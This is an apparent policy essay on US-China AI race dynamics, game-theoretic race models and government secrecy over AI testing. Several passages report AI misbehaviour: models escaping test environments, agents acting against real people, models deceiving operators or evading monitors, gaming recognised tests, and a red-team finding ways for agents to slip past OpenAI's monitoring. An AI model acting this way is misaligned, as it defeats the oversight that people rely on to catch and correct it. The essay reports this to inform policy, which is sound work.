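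Fallout is probably the closest nuclear parallel to loss of control, because governments exposed their own people to radiation through peacetime tests, without any enemy attack. Fallout was also the issue on which scientists helped win their clearest restriction on the weapons themselves. But governments responded by moving most of their tests underground, where testing continued for decades. They could respond to AI incidents similarly, by requiring laboratories to contain their models better while letting the laboratories keep building more powerful ones.

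## Whether the framing feeds an arms race

Advocates who warn defense officials about losing control of AI want them to be more careful. Critics fear that officials will instead conclude that AI will decide who dominates the world and that China might build it first. The United States would then speed up development, China would respond, and both would have less time to learn how to control the systems they were building. This could happen, but commercial rivalry and American policy toward China would probably have produced most of the race even without these warnings.

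### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself. Another can't be sure the steps are purely defensive, so it arms in response, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants a war. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

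Civilian and military uses of AI are very hard to tell apart. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the two are deeply integrated and often work in the same way, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets to know which was which. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognizable, for example by running it on distinct hardware.

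Mistaken beliefs can start a race too. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains that the Soviet Union hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. But the US Air Force believed that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, when the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

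### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China each choose between caution and speed in developing AI. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to a government under three sets of beliefs. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order affects the results.

| What officials mainly believe | Both cautious | Both fast | One fast, one cautious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 each | 2 each | Fast 3, cautious 1 | Each does best by copying the other |
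| A rival's lead is fatal | 4 each | 2 each | Fast 5, cautious 0 | Both go fast |
| Racing endangers everyone | 4 each | 0 each | 1 each | Both are cautious |

In the baseline case, if China is cautious, the United States gets 4 from caution and 3 from speed. The same is true for China, so mutual caution is stable. But if China goes fast, the United States gets 2 from speed and 1 from caution, so a race is stable as well. The United States should be cautious only if it thinks China is more likely than not to be cautious. Katzke and Futerman describe the same type of game in *The Manhattan Trap*.

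Suppose officials hear mainly that a rival's lead would be fatal. Against a cautious rival, going fast is worth 5 and caution is worth 4. Against a fast rival, going fast is worth 2 and caution is worth 0. Going fast is better in both cases, so both countries do it and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each if both had been cautious. If officials hear mainly that racing endangers everyone, caution is better in both cases. It is worth 4 rather than 1 against a cautious rival, and 1 rather than 0 against a fast one.

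One government may be enough to start a race. If American officials come to think a rival's lead would be fatal while Chinese officials keep the baseline view, the United States will race. China would have preferred mutual caution, but its best response is then to race too. Persuading one government that racing endangers everyone can also be enough to prevent a race. If American officials believe this, and Chinese officials know that they do and hold the baseline view, both will be cautious. This fails if Chinese officials think an American lead would be fatal, because they will then race even if the United States is cautious.

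Many advocates say both that racing is dangerous and that losing would be a disaster. Suppose officials agree and value a race at only 1 for each country, but still value racing alone at 5 and trailing at 0. Racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does, and the only change is that both countries end up worse off. Officials who believe a race is dangerous will still race if they think losing is worse. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this problem with the threat of sabotage, which is meant to remove the reward for racing alone.

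### What the race models add

Governments and companies can also choose how careful to be, and formal models include this choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

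Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus the "enmity" between them, so when enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the number that rhetoric could change. An official who thinks Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as an AI catastrophe has an enmity of 1.

Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If enmity is 1, the formulas give each team a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity is 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 80 percent.

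Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if each knows its own capability, and stays at 67 percent if each also knows the other's. A weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness, and a leader cuts corners when it sees a rival close behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to this model, since the best team doesn't always make a discovery first. They call a race "decisive" when a small lead almost guarantees victory. More decisive races are generally riskier, because states gain more by skimping on safety. They also found that it is usually safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, because a state that sees it is far behind may stop trying to win. The exception is a very decisive race, in which closely matched states have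 the most reason to skimp on safety.

This matters for advocates who, like Aschenbrenner, say that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If officials believe them, the race becomes more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against this kind of hype in 2023. They gave the excitement about language models as an example, since experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. That example is less convincing now, because AI has advanced much faster than those experts expected. If a small lead really would be decisive, officials may well find out for themselves, and an advocate who tells them early might at least give them time to negotiate.

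Work on safety can also backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states use a new technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Hatz explains that in their model, investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. So an advocate who persuades the Pentagon to pay for research on control should also ask what the Pentagon will do with a system that is somewhat easier to control.

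Helping the more careful side doesn't always make a race safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. Helping a developer that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduces risk too, but helping one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it. The first result gives some support to Aschenbrenner's plan for a big American lead. The last weakens the case for helping American companies because they seem a little more careful than Chinese ones.

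In Roussel and colleagues' model, loss of control can be much worse than losing the race. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. When two states are almost level, both race unless they think loss of control would be extremely harmful. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other speeds up to overtake it. American and Chinese AI systems now perform almost equally well, which suggests that the two countries are almost level. But they also count computing power as part of a country's lead, and the United States has much more of it.

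We can't use these models to estimate how large the real risk is. They assume that the competitors calculate sensibly. Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues also treat each country as a single competitor, though in the United States companies decide most of what happens. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, gives some experimental support to the idea that a competitor who is behind takes more risks, but its simplified game is very different from a government's decision.

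Some scholars doubt that a faster race is always more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period will be before AGI arrives, when states are unsure what their rivals can do and may miscalculate, and that a faster and more open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, in another paper in the same collection, replies in effect that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends heavily on openness, but governments that think they are in a race have strong reasons to hide their progress.

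### Warnings about race rhetoric

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an early warning about describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race, and worried that people would neglect safety and governance or that conflict would become more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real events, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They also looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation.

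Defense analysts soon took up the concern. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) argues that the idea of an AI arms race is based on a mistaken view of the risks and creates new risks. Most of the scholars Hatz reviews also think "arms race" is the wrong name for AI competition as a whole, because AI has so many civilian uses, but they accept that countries could have an arms race in military AI.

Later critics paid more attention to who benefits from the rhetoric. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that AI companies and their investors had stopped talking about benefits for all humanity and begun describing a contest with China, which helped them win government support and avoid unwelcome rules. Chinese leaders could also hear this message, which was meant for Washington. If they believed that whoever led in AI would dominate permanently, they would have good reason to do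 whatever it took to catch up, or even to attack Taiwan to disrupt the supply of chips.

Werner agreed that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage. She acknowledged that talking about China was almost the only way to get bipartisan support for government spending. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer much the same: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

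Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, arguing in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI while China's strategy prioritizes long-term development. If he is right, American officials could be repeating the mistake about Soviet missiles. But Roussel and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not government policy, but it gives American worries about Chinese superintelligence some basis.

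Research on rhetoric can't easily show whether security language causes rivalry or results from it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and concluded that securitization largely drives the idea of an AI cold war. Officials and commentators think AI is vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. But they may describe AI in security terms because the rivalry is real, in which case changing the language would do less than critics hope.

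### Did safety advocates speed up the race?

To blame safety advocates for the race, we would need to show that governments or companies went faster because of what the advocates said. The strongest example is the Biden administration's chip policy. According to The Wire China, Biden's officials reportedly restricted semiconductor exports partly to keep an American lead in AGI. They later added a "diffusion rule" that limited access to American technology around the world. Few people outside AI companies and groups worried about AI risk were talking about AGI at the time, so officials may well have got the idea from those companies or groups.

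But the next administration's rhetoric undermines this explanation. Trump's officials at first seemed more skeptical about AGI and superintelligence, yet they continued to describe AI as a race that only one country could win. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance warned that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Hegseth said military AI would be a race and that "speed wins".

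Safety advocates also could not have caused the conflict with China or China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, because both are older than the campaign to brief officials about losing control of AI. Werner traces the conflict to the tariffs and trade barriers that began after 2016. China set its goal in 2017, four years before the Harris brothers gave their first briefings.

Companies also race for commercial reasons. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives a recent example. OpenAI says it began a special effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. No foreign government was involved, and no one had said anything about national security. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that face a high risk of disaster and would stop if their rivals did. In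 the model, if companies can't see clearly whether the others have stopped, each holds out, hoping another will give up first.

A safety warning can lead a rival to speed up even if it never mentions a race. When Anthropic announced what Claude Mythos could do, it told defenders what to prepare for and competitors what it had built. In Ding's model, a rival may believe the warning completely and still speed up because it has learned that it is behind. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they are the most likely to stay silent.

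Ding nevertheless found that voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident if preventing the accident is a laboratory's only reason for giving them. A laboratory would not give a warning that sped up its rival unless the warning did more good than harm. The finding may not hold if the laboratory also gets another reward for the warning, such as a government subsidy. The model is about two companies, not two countries, but advocates should be wary of similar effects. A company that wants a defense contract as well as better safety has a reason to give a warning even if the warning speeds up the race.

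On this evidence, safety advocates probably contributed a little to the arms race. They gave officials reasons to think that a lead in AI could be decisive, which may have strengthened the case for chip controls. Most of the pressure came from officials who already wanted to stay ahead of China and from companies competing for customers. The advocates may have had more influence inside the AI companies, where some executives have long believed both that AI could be catastrophic and that the wrong people must not build it first. Werner found this belief in the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. The size of its effect remains uncertain because no one can observe how the last decade would have gone without it.

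### How China has responded

Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) gives a Chinese academic reading of the directives Trump signed in June 2026. Yao Xu and five colleagues think the United States wants light rules for its AI industry and much more government control over AI that matters to national security. They don't see the directives as a move from deregulation to regulation.

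Yao and colleagues are most concerned about the early access that Trump's executive order offers to trusted partners. They think companies and allies that accept American security requirements will get the best models, while others will face more obstacles. AI might then spread through rival blocs, leaving out much of the developing world. They interpret Trump's demand for "controllable" AI mainly as an attempt to stop suppliers from interfering with military systems, and say little about AI escaping human control. If Chinese officials read the directives the same way, they will see American efforts to make AI safer as efforts to keep it from China.

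Yao and colleagues also describe a security dilemma, though they don't use the term. They write that when one country speeds up its use of military AI, others will probably adjust, "generating competitive pressure to catch up". They add that governments know little about how their rivals use AI and have no reliable way to tell one another about accidents. An incident like the one at Hugging Face could look like a deliberate attack if the victim were Chinese.

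Export controls have provoked clearer reactions. Werner lists China's responses to American restrictions on chips and trade up to 2024. China limited exports of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use to make semiconductors, and created a $47.5 billion fund to build up its own chip industry. Nothing suggests that warnings about loss of control prompted these measures.

Both governments went further in 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, covering everyone abroad and foreigners inside the United States, because it worried that military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain them. On November 19 another American rule took effect that requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.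 Chinese laboratories had been using such data centers overseas to get around earlier restrictions.

Between those two American measures, on October 16, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas but would not stop foreigners from using them through websites or apps, AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. The draft resembles the American controls, but that doesn't prove it was retaliation, since a government might want to keep dangerous or valuable models at home whatever its rival did.

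In the race models, chip controls have mixed effects. They can widen the American lead, which may allow American companies to be more careful. But they can also increase enmity by convincing Chinese leaders that the United States wants to keep China permanently behind. A wider lead helps only if American companies use the extra time for safety. So far, American officials have mostly presented the lead as something to protect, and Trump weakened his own order on testing because he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

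Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for measures to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The AI Safety Governance Framework, issued by a Chinese standards committee in September 2024, is more detailed and mentions the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. American advocates can cite these statements in reply to anyone who says that China would never take the danger seriously.

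Chinese calls for "controllable" AI don't clearly show what China would give up. In Chinese policy, "controllable" technology often means technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, much as the Pentagon worries about suppliers who might switch off its AI. A country could pursue that kind of control by building AI faster. The most concrete agreement so far is narrow. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to slow its AI development, which probably made it easier to agree.

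## What secrecy costs AI safety work

Any agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would require each country to learn something about the other's systems. Safety researchers, legislators and allied governments need much of the same information. Defense and intelligence agencies can run tests that nobody else can, but they usually keep the results secret. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told even CAISI, the government's civilian testing center, to stop publishing reports on AI models.

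### How classification works

American officials classify information when they decide that releasing it would harm national security. Under rules that President Obama set in 2009, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with specific authorization can make that decision, and they must be able to describe the harm. They label information confidential if its release would cause damage, secret if the damage would be serious, and top secret if it would be exceptionally grave. Far more people apply these labels to new documents, because anyone who uses classified facts in a document must mark it too. The rules forbid officials to classify something just to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether officials comply.

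To read a classified document, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a promise not to disclose the contents. They must also need the information for their job, a condition called "need to know". This rule limits what one spy can steal, but it can also keep the document from an expert who would have noticed a mistake in it.

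Classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If OpenAI finds that one of its models can escape from a test environment, it can publish the finding, but an NSA employee who tells a reporter about the same result from a classified test could go to prison.

The law is stricter for information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, made nearly everything about designing and building them "Restricted Data" unless the government decides to release it. No official has to judge that a particular fact is dangerous. People call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. In principle, that would include a bomb design generated by an AI model.

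The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows this. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from interviews and unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### What nuclear secrecy achieved

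The historian Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) traces nuclear secrecy back to the scientists themselves. Before the Army took over the bomb project, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish fission research that might help Germany. They withheld, for example, their finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists decided against graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made, but it is a good example for defenders of secrecy. They can also argue that a government can release a secret later but can't undo the release.

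Secrecy did less to protect the bomb itself. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the design to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein also describes how Americans came to imagine "the secret" of the bomb as a kind of formula, though another country mostly needed uranium, factories and engineers to build one.

Officials sometimes used secrecy to protect themselves. Doctors working for the bomb project had injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told its staff to keep documents about human experiments secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The full story came out only in the 1990s. An agency whose own AI system had gone wrong would be tempted to use secrecy the same way.

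Most of the critics in Wellerstein's history, like General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to keep some information secret and publish the rest. Days after Hiroshima, the Army released a long account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, which explained much of the science but left out how to build the weapon. The account was partly meant to show scientists what they could safely discuss.

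### The halt at CAISI

On June 9, 2026, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies.

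The administration doesn't seem to have published the instruction or a reason for it. The Journal linked it to growing concern that models such as Claude Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But the halt also came during an argument over who should test AI, and some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. We can't tell how much officials wanted to protect dangerous details and how much they wanted to control who spoke for the government.

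Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected on national security grounds in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser on June 26 (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's part in testing and accepted that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American AI. But he thought CAISI's published findings helped researchers outside government, and that its reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

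CAISI published again within six weeks. On July 17 it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. On July 23 it and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI later covered another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and issued guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, a subject close to loss of control.

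ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, exaggerated when it said that the center had "stopped publishing its research". But NIST's list of the center's publications shows no report devoted to an American model since the halt. In late 2024, the American and British institutes had published results of joint tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government now seems willing to tell the public about dangerous abilities in Chinese models while saying much less about the more capable American ones.

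Even the reports on Chinese models may have become narrower. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the party, complained in a letter of August 13 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing such findings, although its instructions in Trump's AI plan were to study the subject and publish where appropriate. He asked the commerce secretary to explain this and the June halt.

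The center is also weaker than it was in the spring. Its director resigned in July, and NIST's director has been filling in. According to the Associated Press, two former officials said that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST's official description of the center, titled with its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, still says that it will lead "unclassified evaluations". But an agency can keep an evaluation from the public without classifying it.

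### The unpublished testing rules

The rules for the government's new voluntary testing program are also secret. The White House said it finished them on August 1, 2026. A news story excerpted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, would know the details.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the rules under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on September 1, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. It wanted to know who was taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), time mattered because new models were already going through the process and Congress might have to decide by September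 30 whether to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for a related program.

The White House science office soon handed over 132 pages. Gray boxes covered nearly everything, and the pages showed little except that two officials had taken part in the discussions, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but Cairncross's office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

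There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but it is much harder to see how a hacker would benefit from learning which companies had signed up or which law the government was relying on. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". It could also hide incompetence. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three agencies that designed the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

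### What people can do with a published test

The report on Kimi K3 shows what outsiders gain from publication. CAISI (2026) and its British partner gave the model 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public test built by Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

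Kimi K3 then attacked a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Another laboratory can check this result by running the same public benchmark, and it knows that the testers switched off the American models' safeguards and limited how much text each model could process. Readers can see that the network had no defenders and that nothing happened when the model set off an alarm, so a real company might be harder to attack. A statistician can work out that one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If the result were classified, outsiders might learn only that Kimi K3 was "less capable".

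Publication also lets people compare models. CAISI combines many tests into one scale. A 400-point lead on it means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points better has about a 91 percent chance. The report warns that Kimi K3's position on the scale is especially uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark. Readers can also tell CAISI if they find a mistake. The page lists an update dated August 12.

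Members of Congress use these reports. Budd cited the DeepSeek tests to defend CAISI, and Khanna quoted the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Members can get classified briefings, but they can't quote them in a public letter or ask an independent expert who lacks a clearance whether the tests were sound.

Khanna also cited outside researchers who reported in August that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. People worried about loss of control want to know about such behavior, and it came to light because people outside government could test the model. They can test Chinese models whose developers release the weights, but the government's findings matter more for unreleased American models because outsiders can't test those.

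Allies also benefit from open results. The United States belongs to a network of testing institutes with nine other members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The United States shares secrets much more readily with Australia, Britain and Canada than with the other six members, so much of the network would not see classified results.

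A rival government has even less reason to trust a result it can't examine. If an American agency warned that a common training method made models evade their monitors, but kept the evidence classified, Chinese researchers would probably dismiss the warning as an attempt to slow China down. If the agency published the experiment, they could try to reproduce it. Publishing mainly about the faults of Chinese models won't build trust either.

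In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) argues that AI is improving faster than people's ability to check it, and that the remedy is regular testing against benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Taylor, who helped set up CAISI, now runs an AI company. Public benchmarks would help, but a developer can train a model to do well on a public test.

### The case for secrecy

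Some details are dangerous to publish. A report that explains how a model made a virus more infectious would help anyone who wanted to do the same. If a report shows that a free model will help with hacking, criminals learn which one to download, although they would probably find out quickly anyway.

Publicity can also attract thieves. In a letter about access to advanced models, the Office of Rep. Latta reports that unauthorized users got into Claude Mythos through an outside supplier. They did not steal the weights, but the office warns that restricted models become targets soon after people learn what they can do. This is a reason to be careful about announcing a new ability before the developer has secured the model, but a weaker reason to hide the results for years, because the company itself usually advertises what its model can do.

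Companies may be more candid in private. CAISI's testing depends on developers sharing information, as Nextgov/FCW notes, and a company might not hand over a list of its model's worst failures if it expected the list to be published. The White House order therefore allows for nondisclosure rules and protection of trade secrets.

But confidentiality doesn't always make companies frank. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent security failures. Both sent some information, but Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says neither gave what the members asked for. Companies have their own reasons to withhold information, and a government promise of secrecy could help them do it.

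Aviation has a better system for sharing safety problems. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, removed the names, and published them. An AI company would be harder to disguise than a pilot, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, but the approach might work for smaller incidents.

### The cryptography disclosure

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a much harder decision about what to publish. While testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They informed the US government before telling the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), released on December 5, doesn't name the affected algorithms or explain the attacks. The companies said that the public was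 in no immediate danger and that the newest American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw privately, give it time to write a patch, and then publish. That is harder when the flaw is in the mathematics of an algorithm, because banks, hospitals and governments have to replace the algorithm everywhere they use it, which can take years. Publishing the method now could expose all of them. Even naming the algorithm would tell other governments where to look.

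Withholding the details also causes problems. A hospital doesn't know which of its systems to replace first. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to rely on a leak to the Financial Times to learn that RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, was not broken (Bloomingbit, *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026). But the Americans had briefed the agency, so most cryptographers still have to take the word of two companies and two governments.

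They didn't have to do this with an earlier discovery. On November 30, Anthropic had published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that it did not break the American standards, though they expected the attack to improve. By December 3, NIST had also said it remained confident in its standards. Outside experts could settle the main question within days because they had the papers.

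Treating the discoveries differently was reasonable, since only the later one threatened algorithms people were relying on. But the later discovery may not stay secret, because two companies had already made such discoveries separately, and a third laboratory could do the same. The government also has mixed motives, because the NSA might want to use a weakness to break foreign codes before others fix it. The agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before hackers obtained and released its tool for doing so. In 2017 criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The case for withholding the new methods would be stronger if the companies set a publication date and let independent cryptographers check the work in the meantime.

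### Whether loss of control needs the same secrecy

Most findings about loss of control mainly show developers what to avoid, whereas a weapon design, such as one for a nerve agent, can be used against other people. If a Chinese laboratory learns that a certain kind of training produces models that deceive their operators, and changes its methods, Americans are safer as well.

Recent incidents show that people can describe such failures usefully without giving instructions for repeating them. OpenAI explained how its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, and Britain's AI Security Institute admitted that AI agents in its own tests had acted against real people. Other laboratories could learn from both accounts to watch their tests more closely.

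Some details still deserve protection. If researchers find a gap in a company's monitoring, they should give the company time to close it before they describe it publicly. Publishing the hacking techniques that let a model escape could help criminals. Developers also train new models on text from the internet, so a model might learn to recognize a published test and behave well only while taking it.

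Military value is a more awkward reason for secrecy. Harris and Harris told officials that superintelligence would be useless as a weapon if nobody could control it. An official who accepts this may decide that a good method of control is a military advantage and should stay secret. The United States would then have safer AI, while its rivals would build equally powerful systems without the method. Advocates who use this argument should say explicitly that they want other countries to have the safety techniques too. That position will be hard to defend for some techniques, because one that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better weapon.

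Restricted Data would be an especially bad model for loss of control. It would make every relevant discovery secret until an official released it, including discoveries by university researchers and companies. Many people who could find mistakes in a control method work outside government, and many of them are not American.

### Ways to publish part of the truth

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows one way to report on a company's weaknesses. It describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to watch its own AI agents. A METR researcher and another from Redwood Research had deep access to the system and found several ways for an agent to avoid notice. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error.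 OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such training of its most capable models.

Anthropic has given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR and three other organizations, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These arrangements let the public learn about a problem while the company protects its code and trade secrets. But the companies agreed to them voluntarily and could presumably end them.

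Governments can also keep the test questions secret and publish the scores. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on data their developers have never seen, so developers can't train them on the answers. The program begins with image analysis, but the same method could work for more dangerous subjects.

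Britain's institute, UK AISI, has published more of its results over time. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that for its first two years it mainly shared results with officials and AI companies. The trends in its December 2025 overview, drawn from tests of more than 30 models, reveal little sensitive information, but a hospital can't use them to judge whether a particular model is safe. The institute has since published results for individual American models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed one of the simulated attacks from start to finish.

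Americans can sometimes learn more about American models from the British government than from their own. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their new models listed several weaknesses that the British government's AI institute had discovered, but none from CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI may have found some and told only the companies or other agencies.

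CAISI is at least still publishing its methods. On November 24, 2026, it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do without it. Outside experts have until February 22, 2027, to point out mistakes. They can improve the tests this way, but they will still need the results to know whether any particular model is dangerous.
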